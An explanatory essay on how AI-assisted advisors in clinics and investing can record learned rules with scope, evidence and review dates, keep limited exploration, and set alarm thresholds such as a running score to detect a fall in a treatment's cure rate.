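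Investment advisors can run both versions on the same trading days, which makes pairing easier, but those days should come after the model's training data ends. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

If drug B wins the trial, the clinic could store the rule in this form:

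- Rule: Recommend drug B for a simple bladder infection if the patient has taken drug A in the past three months.
- Scope: Adults without an allergy to drug B.
- Evidence: Randomized trial with 162 patients at ten clinics.
- Review: In six months, or earlier if cure rates change.

The stated scope is Tang and colleagues' remedy for lessons that are too broad. The evidence count and review date are untested. The evidence count addresses a weakness in Nakayashiki's experiment, where the models could not tell that a lesson came from a single run. The review date would have helped with the evolved rules in the token game, which became outdated when the multiplier fell. The drawbacks are that someone has to carry out the reviews and the advisor has more text to read.

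Once the rule is in force, no patient who recently took drug A will get it again, so the clinics cannot learn from treatment results whether it has become the better choice. To find out, they could still give it to one in 20 of these patients. With 300 eligible patients a year across the ten clinics, 15 would get drug A, and about three more treatments would fail than under the rule. Doctors could defend this only if a failure is mild and they can quickly switch drugs. They could not justify sending pneumonia patients with asthma home to collect similar data. Laboratory tests of the bacteria might provide some of the information without risk to patients.

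An investment advisor can often check how a rejected option turned out, because a stock's price is public whether or not the advisor buys it. Wang followed stocks after the agents had sold them and found that the stocks beat the market by an average of 0.32% over the next five trading days.

### The cost of reacting slowly

An advisor that ignores bad luck will also be slow to notice when a treatment stops working. Suppose the bacteria become resistant and drug A's cure rate falls from 90% to 60% for all patients, while drug B still cures 80%. The clinic could set an alarm to prompt an investigation after every failure, or only after two or three in a row.

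It could also keep a running score, starting at zero. Each failure adds 3 points and each cure subtracts 1, but the score never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 10. The table gives the average performance of each method.

| Alarm | Patients between false alarms, if the drug still cures 90% | Patients before the alarm, if the rate falls to 60% | Extra failures before the alarm, compared with using drug B |
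|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Two failures in a row | 110 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Three failures in a row | 1,110 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Running score of 10 | 950 | 14 | 2.9 |

Waiting for three failures in a row instead of reacting to each one makes false alarms 111 times rarer, but the clinic takes almost ten times as long to notice the resistance. The running score is a better compromise than three in a row because it also counts failures separated by a cure or two. It still takes time to detect a change, and smaller changes take longer. If drug A's cure rate fell only to 75%, the score would take an average of 42 patients to reach 10.

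The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a failed treatment could kill a patient, the clinic should accept more false alarms, especially if it can check each one with a laboratory test before changing the rule. News of resistance at a neighboring hospital would also justify a lower threshold, because the same failures would then be more likely to reflect a real change.

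The number of decisions matters just as much. With 500 patients a year, the running score would detect the fall to 60% in about ten days and give a false alarm about once every two years. For an investment advisor that made one comparable decision a month, the score would take an average of 14 months to detect an equally large fall in the success rate.
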